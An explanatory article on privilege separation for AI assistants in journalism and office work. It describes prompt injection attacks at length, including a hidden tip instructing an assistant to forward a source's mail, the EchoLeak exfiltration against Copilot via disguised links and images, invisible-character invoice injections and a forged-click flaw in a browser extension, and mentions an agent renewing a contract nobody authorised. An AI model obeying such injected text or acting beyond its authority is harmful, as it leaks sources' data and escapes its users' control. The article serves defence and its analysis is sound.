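# Privilege separation for AI assistants: limiting what chatbots and agents can access in journalism and other sensitive work

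## How an assistant's permissions become a risk

An AI assistant answers requests in ordinary language using a large language model, a program that predicts how a text will continue. Early chatbots could only reply, but current assistants can also search mailboxes, open documents, browse the web and send messages. They do this through tools, which are functions the model can call, and connectors, which are standing links to outside accounts such as Gmail or a shared drive. An assistant that takes a series of such steps on its own to finish a task is called an agent. It usually acts with the permissions of the person it works for, so it can open whatever that person can.

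Privilege separation, a computer security idea that predates AI assistants, means splitting a system so that the part exposed to outsiders lacks the permissions an attacker would want. It matters for assistants because they read a lot of text written by people other than their users, and language models sometimes follow instructions in that text. It matters especially to journalists and others who keep other people's secrets.

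### The reporter's inbox

Suppose a newspaper publishes an email address for tips, and the tips arrive in the same mailbox a reporter uses to correspond with sources. The reporter has connected an assistant that can search the whole mailbox, read any message and send mail. Each morning the reporter asks it to summarise the night's tips.

One morning, twelve tips arrive. Eleven are ordinary, but the twelfth contains a plausible paragraph about a planning dispute and, hidden from the reporter, an instruction to find the messages from a particular source and forward them to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction, the reporter still gets a summary of the twelve tips, but the model has also leaked the source's messages.

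The twelfth tip is untrusted content, meaning any text or image that could have come from someone other than the user or the operator. The attack is a prompt injection, which is text in untrusted content that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Sending the private messages out is called exfiltration. The programmer Simon Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* describes a real case from January 2026 that differs from the invented one mainly in scale. A user of the email product Superhuman asked its assistant to summarise recent mail, and one hostile message made the assistant send an attacker content from dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones. The company treated the flaw as urgent and fixed it.

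### Why the model may obey

An assistant's software runs in a loop, which *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes step by step. The software keeps a running record, called the context, that begins with the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools. It then adds the reporter's request. The model processes the whole record and produces a continuation, in this case a call to the tool that fetches new mail. The software runs the tool and adds the full text of all twelve tips to the end of the same record. The model then processes the whole record again and produces the next continuation, which may be the finished summary or another tool call.

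In that loop, every word in the record can influence what comes next, including the words of tips the assistant was only asked to summarise. If the most likely continuation after the twelfth tip is a search for the source's name, the software runs that search with the reporter's permissions.

Older software had a similar weakness, which programmers have largely fixed. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers stopped this by sending commands and form entries to the database separately, so that it never treats an entry as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that a language model has no separate channel for commands, "only ever 'next token'", and that developers may therefore never fully eliminate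 prompt injection.

Developers label which parts of the record came from the user and which from a tool, and they train the model to give them different weight. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much these labels count inside the model. They wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise from the model's internal activity which label a passage carried. Because only the labels varied, the classifier could not rely on differences in the text. They then gave the models real user messages falsely labelled as tool output. Across four models, the way the text sounded outweighed its label, and the classifier still rated it 76 to 88% likely to be the user's.

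The same measurement predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the researchers kept the malicious command fixed and varied only the text around it. The success rate rose from 2% when the command registered least as the user's own words to 70% when it registered most. The four models are mid-sized, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest commercial systems.

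A harmless trial from November 2026 suggests that the weakness still exists. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes giving two assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five visible problems and a sixth that only software could read. Both noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway.

Even so, assistants have become much better at resisting prompt injection. Willison's log for 2026 describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people sent an assistant 6,000 emails and failed to extract its secret. It also describes a test commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 injection attempts against its coding agent succeeded with the company's newer models. These results should give the reporter some comfort, but the 720 attempts drew on only 72 scenarios, and even 720 fully independent failures would be compatible with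 a true success rate of around 0.4%. An attacker who studies a particular defence can also do far better than a fixed test. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises work in which 14 researchers aimed such adaptive attacks at 12 published defences. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

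Criminals have also sent phishing emails that target both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant, according to the security company Barracuda (Mascellino, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, 2026). Anyone can email a tips address, and a single leak is enough to expose a source's identity.

### Harm without an attacker

An assistant with the reporter's permissions can do damage even when every tip is honest. If the reporter asks it to send a summary to an editor called Chris, it might pick the wrong Chris from the address book. While tidying the tips folder, it might delete a thread that looked like a duplicate. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives a subtler example, in which an agent that processes invoices renews an expiring document-signing subscription so that it can keep processing them. The vendor and the amount may be within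 the rules, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. OpenAI points out that a working login does not settle which actions belong to the task.

An assistant can also expose information while doing exactly what the reporter wanted. The model usually runs on a provider's computers, so the tips, and any source messages the assistant opens, go to that company. OpenAI notes that this can happen even when the surrounding software runs on an organisation's own machines. A court may later order the provider to hand over whatever it has kept.

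These three sources of harm (an attacker's instructions, the model's own mistakes, and disclosure to the provider) call for partly different remedies. Even a perfect detector of hostile text wouldn't stop the assistant from sending a summary to the wrong Chris. Removing the assistant's ability to send mail would prevent both the theft and the misdirected summary, but the provider would still receive every message the assistant read. Only limiting what the assistant can read helps against all three, because a message that never enters the context can't be stolen through the assistant, mishandled by it or stored on the provider's servers.

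### Data, accounts and actions

An assistant's scope consists of the data it can read, the accounts it can use, and the actions it can take with them. In the example, the assistant can read the reporter's entire correspondence, although the task needs only last night's tips. The reporter's own login may also open the newspaper's shared drive and contact list, while a separate account for tips would open neither. Actions include loading a web page and drafting, sending or deleting messages. Some actions are also exits, which are routes by which data can leave.

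OpenAI proposes a useful test for any such arrangement, which is to ask what is the most serious thing the agent can complete before somebody else has to make a decision. The reporter's assistant can forward the whole archive. Requiring the reporter to approve each outgoing message would limit the damage, though perhaps less than it seems to. The assistant could still read sensitive mail, and data could still leave by a route nobody anticipated, such as an image that loads from an attacker's server when a message opens.

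In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, the industry body Frontier Model Forum discusses nearly the same inbox attack. It suggests letting the agent process mail only from trusted senders, restricting its access to the inbox, or allowing it to write only to approved recipients, and concedes that each limit makes the agent less useful. A tips address has fewer options, because accepting mail only from trusted senders would defeat its purpose. That leaves the reporter to limit the data, accounts or actions available to the agent.

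### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf a "confused deputy." Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an example at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. Users could also choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the file, and the billing records were lost.

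The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. According to Hardy, the problem arose because the compiler "serves two masters". It held one authority from the operators and another from the user, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. Hardy proposed handing over each permission together with the thing it applied to. The operators would give the compiler a key to the statistics file, and the user would give it a key to the output file. The user could not give it a key to the billing file, because the user would not have one.

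The reporter's assistant is in the compiler's position because it has the reporter's authority over the mailbox while it processes a stranger's requests. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because nobody can yet repair them the way programmers could repair the compiler. The model's privileges should therefore drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. The stranger who sent the twelfth tip has no right to search the reporter's mail, so the assistant shouldn't be able to search it while reading that tip.

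### Least privilege and the OpenSSH precedent

That advice is a strict form of a principle Jerome Saltzer formulated in 1974, that every program should run with "the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job" (quoted in course slides by Seamons, 2017). An assistant that summarises tips needs to read them, but it doesn't need access to the rest of the mailbox or permission to send messages.

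Least privilege offers less protection when a task requires broad access. Suppose the reporter wants to know whether a new tip contradicts something a source wrote last year. The assistant now needs both the tip and the source's mail, so an attacker who takes control of it gets access to both. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) addresses this problem in OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to a computer over a network. The OpenSSH server needs broad rights over the machine, for example to check passwords and open sessions. It also has to process data from anyone on the internet who connects, and in older versions one programming error in the code handling that data could give a stranger control of the whole machine.

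They split the program into two processes. An unprivileged process handles all network traffic and, before login, can access only an empty directory in the file system. A second process, the monitor, holds the special rights and does not handle raw network traffic. When the unprivileged process needs something done, such as a password check, it sends the monitor a request from a short, fixed list. The monitor carries out the request if it is allowed at that stage of the login and shuts down otherwise. The secret key that proves the server's identity stays in the monitor, and the unprivileged process can only request signatures made with it.

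After the change, about two thirds of the code, counting outside libraries, ran without special rights. Provos and colleagues reviewed earlier security holes in OpenSSH and found that the split would have contained them, including one in a compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found. They altered only about 950 of 44,000 lines, added some 3,000, and saw no meaningful slowdown. OpenSSH's documentation now describes the split as mandatory.

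Most assistants have had nothing comparable. According to Kim and colleagues, each agent in 2025 operated by default as a single unit with full access to every tool and all data, even while processing an attacker's text. But OpenSSH's design is hard to apply to assistants. Its monitor can work from a short list because the legitimate requests are few and predictable, whereas "forward this message" is sometimes exactly what a reporter wants. OpenSSH also gives the unprivileged process a user's rights only after that user has logged in, when the data can reasonably be assumed to come from the user. The reporter's assistant has the user's rights from the start and continues to receive messages from strangers. Researchers have since designed assistants in which one model holds the permissions and another reads the mail.

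### Two tests for a risky combination

People who use an assistant can't rebuild it, but they can choose what to connect to it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. An attacker could steal data through an assistant that has all three, and the remedy is to remove one. The reporter's assistant has all three. Removing external communication takes more than disabling the send button, because a web request, a loaded image or a link the user clicks can also carry data to an attacker.

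Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, a related rule for developers published in October 2025, allows an agent at most two of three properties within one session: (A) it processes untrustworthy inputs, (B) it has access to sensitive systems or private data, (C) it changes state or communicates externally. An agent that needs all three must not act autonomously, and at a minimum needs human approval for its actions or some other reliable check. An agent may switch from one pair of properties to another during a session, provided the switch breaks the chain from hostile input to private data to outside effect. For example, the reporter's assistant might first read tips and send acknowledgements without access to the archive, then permanently lose the ability to send or change anything before it can open the archive.

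Meta's rule differs from Willison's test mainly in the words "changes state". An assistant that can read the tips, read the source's mail and delete messages passes Willison's test if it cannot send anything out. A hostile tip could still make it delete everything the source has sent. Kim and colleagues describe the same kind of harm on a computer's file system, where a user asks for a summary of the news and text on a web page causes the agent to erase the user's files. Meta's rule covers both cases. Willison, who had acknowledged that the trifecta covers only data theft, welcomed the addition.

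| What the assistant can do | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Harm still possible if it runs unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read tips, read sources' mail, send | Fails | Needs approval | Theft of sources' messages |
| Read tips, read sources' mail, delete; no exits | Passes | Needs approval | Loss of sources' messages |
| Read tips and sources' mail only; no exits | Passes | Passes | A false or slanted summary |
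| Read readers' comments, post replies publicly; no private data | Passes | Passes | False statements in the newspaper's name |

The last row shows a gap in both tests. Meta's original diagram marked as safe the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things. Willison soon updated his post praising the rule to object that this combination can do harm even without access to private data.

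In a tips inbox, the untrusted content and the private data are partly the same. Any of the other eleven tips might come from someone who would lose their job if the tip got out. Moving the tips to a separate account protects the established sources but leaves those eleven people exposed to whoever sent the twelfth. Since Meta's rule applies to each session, one remedy would be to summarise each tip in a fresh session that contains nothing else.

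The rule's provision for human approval looks like its weakest point. In an Anthropic experiment, also covered in Willison's log, 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. Partway through the session, Anthropic replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. An automated check would have blocked 89%, still letting through about one in nine. Meta warns that users may confirm blindly, and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. Meta also excludes an agent's own mistakes from the rule, so an assistant that passes may still send the summary to the wrong Chris if that Chris is an approved recipient.

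## One email to Microsoft 365 Copilot: limiting access to mail and documents

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that a stranger could extract private data from it by sending an employee one email, without the employee clicking on anything. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it in May. It became public on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the standard catalogue of software flaws. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

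*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account of the attack. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) later analysed the public record without rerunning the attack. Copilot had no ability to send email, so a reporter who tried to guard against prompt injection by withholding that permission would have been just as exposed.

### From the inbox to the attacker's server

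Copilot answers employees' questions about their organisation's own material. It searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history, picks out passages that seem relevant, and adds them to the context with the question. Only employees can question Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and the search used outside emails as sources without separating them from the organisation's own documents.

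Aim's researchers made Copilot more likely to retrieve their email by covering many common workplace subjects in it. The victim still had to ask Copilot something, so "zero-click" here means that ordinary use of the product was enough to trigger the attack. Reddy and Gujral report second-hand that Microsoft's patches included options to exclude outside communications from Copilot's answers in certain contexts.

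Microsoft used a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, to catch prompt injections before the model processed them, but the classifier let the email through. The email's text then shared a context with the employee's private material, and Copilot complied with the email's request for the most sensitive information available.

Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Copilot was a confused deputy. It lacked a rule tying each piece of text to the rights of the person who wrote it. The option to exclude outside mail is a crude version of one.

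The attacker could use the email to steal only what was in Copilot's context at that moment: the passages retrieved for the question, the earlier conversation, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. An employee who asked about a pending lawsuit would therefore have lost more sensitive information than one who asked about holiday policy.

The researchers then got the data out through Copilot's answers, which can include links and images. Copilot's software removed outside links, but it recognised only the usual way of writing them, so the researchers used another. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers replaced it with an image. Browsers load images automatically by sending a request to the server that holds them, and the address in that request can carry data.

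A second safeguard let the browser load images only from sites Microsoft had approved, and the attacker's server was not among them. The list did include some of Microsoft's own services, however, and a few of those would fetch a page from any address on request, so it gave little protection. The researchers first used one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation. They then found one in Teams that didn't require this.

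Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from content that arrives from outside. Neither they nor Ravia explains what Microsoft did about the Teams service.

The employee would have had trouble noticing any of this. The email included an instruction not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the sources it cited. At most, the employee saw what looked like a broken image. Copilot relied on the model to list the sources that had influenced an answer, even though a source could contain an instruction to leave it out. Such an instruction would not have affected a log kept by the surrounding software.

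### What customers could have done

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. As far as Aim knows, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. But an organisation could have reduced the possible loss by limiting which files each employee could open.

Reddy and Gujral's most useful proposal is to divide Copilot's search by origin. Copilot would search internal sources by default, use outside mail only when the user asked for it, and avoid combining the two in one answer. They argue that EchoLeak would fail by design if Copilot never used mail from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. This applies privilege separation to search, and it would have stopped the attack as Aim described it.

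The rule has some gaps. If an employee forwards a strange email to a colleague or pastes part of it into a memo, the outside text becomes internal text. The rule also suits an ordinary company better than a newspaper, because a reporter's most valuable mail often comes from unknown outsiders. Reddy and Gujral's table of which defences would stop which steps deserves some caution too, because the ratings are their own judgement. The text around the table refers to tests, but they state elsewhere that they ran no experiments.

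### Why the filter did not hold

The email got past Microsoft's classifier because it was worded as a request to the employee and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Many legitimate office emails also ask people to gather documents and follow a procedure, so a filter strict enough to stop the hostile one would stop many of those too. Ravia, who considers such emails very hard but not impossible to detect, adds that developers have few good examples of real injections to train on, while attackers can choose any topic, tone or language. Aim sells its own guardrail, so it had a commercial reason to stress the failure of existing ones.

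Stronger evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the study of 12 defences that Willison summarised. Four of the 12 were filters like Microsoft's, including Google's commercial product Model Armor. The researchers attacked them with an automated search. A program tried injections, recorded whether the filter flagged each one and with what confidence, and kept the more successful ones. A language model then wrote variations on those for the next round. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% of the time against the fourth.

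Many of the winning texts read like routine office messages, as Aim's email had. One described deleting a file as part of company policy for rescheduling a meeting. The filters could not have flagged such texts without more false alarms, and they already had a higher false-alarm rate than the other defences. Combining several filters did not solve the problem.

Training the model to resist attacks worked no better. Attacks from a fixed test set succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, which was trained this way, while those found by the search succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues got similar results against Spotlighting, which marks parts of the context so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted. Fixed attacks succeeded about 1% of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95%.

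The Spotlighting result weakens another of Reddy and Gujral's proposals, which is to wrap outside emails in tags and tell the model never to obey what is inside. They cite the Spotlighting research in support. Such tags might have stopped the email Aim sent, but Aim could probably have written another that got past them, particularly since Ye and colleagues found that how a passage sounds influences models more than its label does.

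The study by Nasr and colleagues favoured the attacker in some ways, since it set no tight limit on computing power and let the automated search see the filter's confidence score. A stranger writing to a newspaper gets no such feedback, though this may protect the newspaper less than one would hope. The study also included a competition in which more than 500 people, with only limited information about the systems, produced 123 successful injections against the filters in the strictest setting. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively broke every scenario. Aim's researchers also beat Microsoft's filter from outside the company.

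Keeping a defence secret also offers limited protection. A system called MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model still tries to take the same actions. The search defeated MELON 76% of the time without details of how it worked and 95% of the time with them.

Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. All 12 defences in the study try to stop attacks from manipulating the model or to detect when they have. None limits what a manipulated model can access, so the study is not evidence against privilege separation.

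### Whether better models will be enough

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones resist injection better. According to figures Anthropic published in February 2026 and VentureBeat reported, an injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without additional safeguards. In June, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside testing company.

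If this continues, one could argue that separation will stop being worth the trouble. Every restriction makes an assistant less useful every day, to stop an attack that almost never works. Employers already accept a similar risk when they let staff keep their mailboxes, even though people sometimes fall for phishing emails.

The best reply is that Opus 4.6 was much more vulnerable when it operated a graphical interface. With extended reasoning switched on, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's safeguards. The same model had looked invulnerable in a different setting, and neither setting was an office mailbox.

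Repeated attempts also make an attack much more likely to succeed. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, 12 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. The actual success rate rose much more slowly, which suggests that some of the attacks never worked on this model while others worked quickly. An attacker doesn't know in advance which attacks will work, but sending another email takes almost no effort. Even if only one hostile email in a thousand succeeded, a thousand independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

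Users also don't necessarily get the strongest model. Microsoft chose the model for Copilot, which was running on OpenAI's GPT-4 when Aim attacked it. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", in a passage quoted by the blog Agentic CPA. That forecast is a year old and predates most of the recent progress, so it shouldn't carry too much weight.

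How far better models reduce the need for separation depends on how much harm a single failure would do. A very low rate of successful attacks may be good enough for an assistant that sorts newsletters, but a reporter cannot undo the exposure of a source.

### Invoices with instructions for software

Until recently, criminals used prompt injection in email for few purposes. In June, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections their employer, the email protection company Sublime Security, had seen in real attacks were meant to fool security software into rating a malicious email as safe. In July another security company, Proofpoint, reported that criminals were advertising tools for attacks on assistants. Some of the services, which could produce hostile emails and PDF files, started at about $150 a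 month, according to eSecurity Planet's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime observed on 22 October 2026, two weeks after Mascellino reported Barracuda's similar discovery. The campaign targeted assistants that can take actions. The emails carried invoices for around $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company. The senders posed as founders or chief executives of the targeted organisations, invented earlier messages to make a thread, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. Most recipients were financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts.

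This much is ordinary invoice fraud. The emails also contained characters that software can read but mail programs do not display. These characters spelled out an instruction to forward the email and its attached PDF to an accounts-payable address.

That address was at the target's own organisation. The attackers apparently wanted the invoice to reach the people who pay invoices, or the software that processes them, from a colleague's mailbox. An invoice forwarded by the financial controller looks more trustworthy than one from a stranger. The attackers did not want any data, and the attack works even on an assistant with no access to private data, so Willison's test for data theft would have missed it. A rule that let the assistant write only to colleagues would also have allowed the attack.

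Sublime tried the hidden text on several models. Some never mentioned it, others included it in their summaries, and a few recognised the injection and recommended reporting the email. Trent gives no example of an assistant that forwarded an invoice, so the campaign is evidence of what criminals are attempting but not much evidence of how often they succeed.

Trent recommends using software to remove invisible characters before a message reaches the model. Unlike a classifier, this software does not have to guess what the sender meant. But it only stops instructions hidden in those characters, and Aim's email got through by sounding like ordinary business. Even Sublime Security acknowledges that no complete technical solution exists in *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, a page advertising its filters. The company lists privilege separation and limits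 on the model's data among the ways to reduce the risk.

### Limiting a mailbox

A user who connects an assistant to Gmail sees a screen listing the permissions the assistant requests. Google documents what each permission allows. The main ones differ as follows.

| Gmail permission | Read mail | Write drafts | Send | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | Labels and headers only | No | No | No |
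| gmail.readonly | Yes | No | No | No |
| gmail.send | No | No | Yes | No |
| gmail.compose | Drafts only | Yes | Yes | Drafts only |
| gmail.modify | Yes | Yes | Yes | To the trash |
| mail.google.com (full access) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permanently |

Many people would like an assistant that writes replies but leaves the sending to them. Google offers no permission for this, because any permission that covers drafts also covers sending. That includes the permission for add-ons, which are small programs that run inside Gmail and can have access only while the user has them open.

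A developer can still limit an assistant to drafts by giving the model a tool that saves drafts and no tool that sends them. The login behind the tool can send mail, so the restriction depends on the developer's software. It would fail if that software had a flaw, or if the model could run its own code and obtain the login. A reporter who wants Google to enforce the limit can grant only gmail.readonly, have the assistant write its reply in the chat window, and copy the text into Gmail by hand.

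Even an assistant limited to gmail.readonly can leak data when its answer is displayed, as happened in EchoLeak. A read-only assistant is much safer if it shows answers as plain text, without images or clickable links.

Labels and folders are weaker boundaries than they appear. Suppose the reporter labels the night's tips and tells the assistant to read only those. None of Google's permissions covers a single label, so the assistant's login still gives it access to the entire mailbox. If the restriction is just a sentence in the assistant's instructions, a hostile tip could include text that persuades the assistant to ignore it. If the developer has built the restriction into the search tool, nothing the model writes can override it, but the reporter has to trust the developer's code. An assistant that can also edit Gmail's filters, which sort incoming mail automatically, might gain access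 to more mail by changing which messages get the label.

A separate account for tips is a firmer boundary because the assistant's login can't open the main mailbox. The reporter can set up a rule in the main mailbox that forwards selected messages to the assistant's account, provided the assistant can't change the rule. But if the reporter replies to tips from the tips account and continues the conversations there, correspondence with sources will build up where the assistant can read it.

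The narrowest Gmail permission for reading mail is gmail.metadata, which covers labels and headers but not the body of the message. It would be enough for counting tips or spotting repeat senders. It reduces untrusted content but doesn't eliminate it, because headers include the subject line, which the sender writes. It also reveals who has been writing to the reporter, which a source may need to hide.

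Google also classifies its permissions as non-sensitive, sensitive or restricted. These classes determine how closely Google checks an app before the public can use it, and they don't measure the danger from prompt injection. Permission to read the whole mailbox is classed as restricted, permission to send mail in the user's name as sensitive, and permission to write and send mail from an add-on as non-sensitive.

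None of these permissions limits who can receive the mail an assistant sends. That limit has to come from the developer or the organisation's mail server. The October campaign suggests that approving a whole organisation is too broad, and that a short list of exact addresses is better. For the reporter's morning summary, a list with one editor on it would be enough. The reporter could also approve each message, though that check has the weaknesses already described.

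Trent suggests a simple test of such limits, which is to connect the assistant to a test mailbox, send it messages that contain known injections, and see whether it forwards anything or takes any other action. If it does, the limits need repair, but a pass covers only the attacks in the test, as Nasr and colleagues' results for fixed test sets show.

### Shared files that too many people can open

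Copilot can search whatever its user can open, and in most organisations that is more than the user realises. For example, someone may share a folder with the whole company for a meeting and never remove the access, or a former team may keep access to a project that has since become confidential. This over-sharing often did little harm in the past because people rarely came across files they weren't looking for. An assistant that searches every accessible file for relevant passages can find them in seconds, and anything it retrieves enters its context.

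Over-sharing also gives an attacker more people to target. If a newsroom of 200 can open a folder on an investigation, a hostile email can expose it by reaching the assistant of any of them, including people who have never heard of the investigation. Restricting the folder to four reporters would not have stopped EchoLeak, but it would have prevented an email to any of the other 196 from exposing the folder.

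Permission to edit matters as well as permission to read. Attackers can plant instructions in documents as well as emails, and Reddy and Gujral's description of the threat includes documents sent from outside. A shared folder that freelancers or outside partners can write to is therefore untrusted content, even though it sits among the organisation's own files. A search that sorts material only into "internal" and "external" might well misclassify it as internal.

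The simplest remedy is to give the assistant its own folder. The reporter copies in the documents a task needs, connects the assistant through an account that can open only that folder, and removes the documents afterwards. Google Drive, unlike Gmail, has a permission called drive.file that gives an app access only to files it has created or the user has chosen to open with it.

An assistant limited to one folder is less convenient than one that can search everything, because it can't find a forgotten memo from three years ago that answers today's question. The limit is usually worth the inconvenience for material about confidential sources, but usually not for published articles and press releases. A newsroom could therefore let the assistant search its published archive freely while keeping source files in a place the assistant's account cannot open.

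## Claude for Chrome and other browser assistants: limiting sites and logins

Google can stop an assistant whose only Gmail permission is gmail.readonly from sending mail, even if an attacker has tricked the model. A browser assistant doesn't go through those permissions. It opens Gmail as a web page where the user is already logged in, so it can do whatever the page allows, including sending mail, deleting it and changing the filters. The same applies to the user's bank, shared documents and every other site where the browser is logged in. Browsers have an old and effective way of keeping these sites apart, but browser makers designed it to control web pages, not assistants.

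### The same-origin rule

When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a small piece of data called a cookie, and the browser sends it back with every later request to that site. The site treats any request that carries the cookie as coming from the user. A browser can hold dozens of these logins at once, which would be dangerous if a page on one site could use them to read the user's pages on other sites.

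The same-origin policy stops a script from one origin from reading data belonging to another unless the other site allows it. An origin is the combination of a protocol (such as https), a host name (such as mail.google.com) and a port number. A script on a gardening forum therefore can't read the Gmail page in the next tab.

The same-origin policy doesn't restrict the user, who can read an email in one tab and type its contents into a form in another. A browser agent also reads pages, clicks and types, so it can carry information between sites in the same way. Wang, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how often browser agents violate the policy (*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, 2026). Existing products violated it frequently, with or without an attack. The researchers then added an enforcement mechanism, SOPGuard, to the open-source browser BrowserOS, and report that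 it enforced the policy with little loss of utility or speed.

Banning transfers between sites would make these assistants much less useful. On 15 October 2026, OpenAI gave its ChatGPT extension for Chrome the ability to read a user's open tabs and, in one of its modes, to operate them. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) quotes OpenAI's suggested requests, which include copying vendors' prices from several tabs into a comparison sheet and comparing contractors before drafting an email to one. Both move data across origins at the user's request. The old rule could be applied without considering what the user wanted, but any rule for agents requires a judgement about the user's wishes, which an attacker can try to influence.

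### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

An attacker can also exploit a browser assistant without showing the model any hostile text. Anthropic's assistant, now called Claude in Chrome, is an extension, a small program that a user adds to the browser, and most people have several from different makers. In July 2026 the security company Manifold Security reported a flaw that let another extension start some of Claude's built-in tasks, including ones that read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the extension's current version and confirmed the finding.

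The flaw was left over from one that the security company LayerX had found in late April. Claude's extension had accepted commands from any script running on claude.ai, Anthropic's website, even if another extension had put the script there. An extension with no permissions could give Claude any instructions and make it act in Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. Anthropic's software had checked which site a command came from but not which program had sent it.

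In May, Anthropic limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks. Three are practice exercises for new users, three operate DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's mail, latest document and calendar. TechRadar reports that the Salesforce task can modify sales leads, so not all of the tasks are read-only.

A click on a particular button on claude.ai starts these tasks. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude's extension didn't check the mark. Any other extension that could run a script on claude.ai could therefore fake the click and start one of the nine tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that Anthropic had limited what could be requested but not who could make the request.

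The harm this flaw could do depended on one setting. In the default mode, "Ask before acting", the user had to click an approval box before Claude read anything. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 (high) in that mode on the industry's standard severity scale. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran without approval, and the rating rose to 9.6 (critical). Changing the model made no difference because the error was in the extension's code, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have opened the mailbox.

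The flaw was less useful to some attackers than these ratings suggest. An extension that can read and change data on every website, as many ad blockers can, can already read an open Gmail page without Claude's help. The flaw mattered more for extensions that could reach claude.ai but not Gmail. The demonstration that The Hacker News describes also covers only the start of the task, and a thief would still have to capture what Claude read. But a forged click could make an ordinary prompt injection easier, because the attacker might choose when Claude opened the inbox. In EchoLeak, the hostile email could do nothing until the victim asked Copilot a question.

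Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May, along with a second one that could let the extension start with its approval checks off. Anthropic acknowledged both reports the next day and then closed them. It said the forged click was part of the problem LayerX had reported, which "remains open pending a complete fix". It dismissed the second report, saying that only the extension itself could trigger that behaviour, for tasks the user had already chosen to run unattended. Manifold replied that a later bug could let outsiders trigger it too.

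Anthropic marked its internal report on the LayerX problem as resolved before 9 June, but on 7 July Manifold found the relevant code unchanged after eight releases. Manifold had proposed a one-line fix for the forged click, yet The Hacker News found no patch as of 14 July. Closing a duplicate report is normal, but leaving such a small fix undone for at least seven weeks is harder to defend.

The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes research from September in which a single extension hijacked AI features in Claude and four other products. Some of the demonstrations accessed files, sensors and browser data.

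### Google's limits on which sites an agent can use

Google has published a detailed design for keeping an agent away from sites its task doesn't need. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) assumes that the planner, the Gemini model that reads pages and proposes each step, is vulnerable to prompt injection. Google therefore gives some decisions to components that don't see unfiltered web content.

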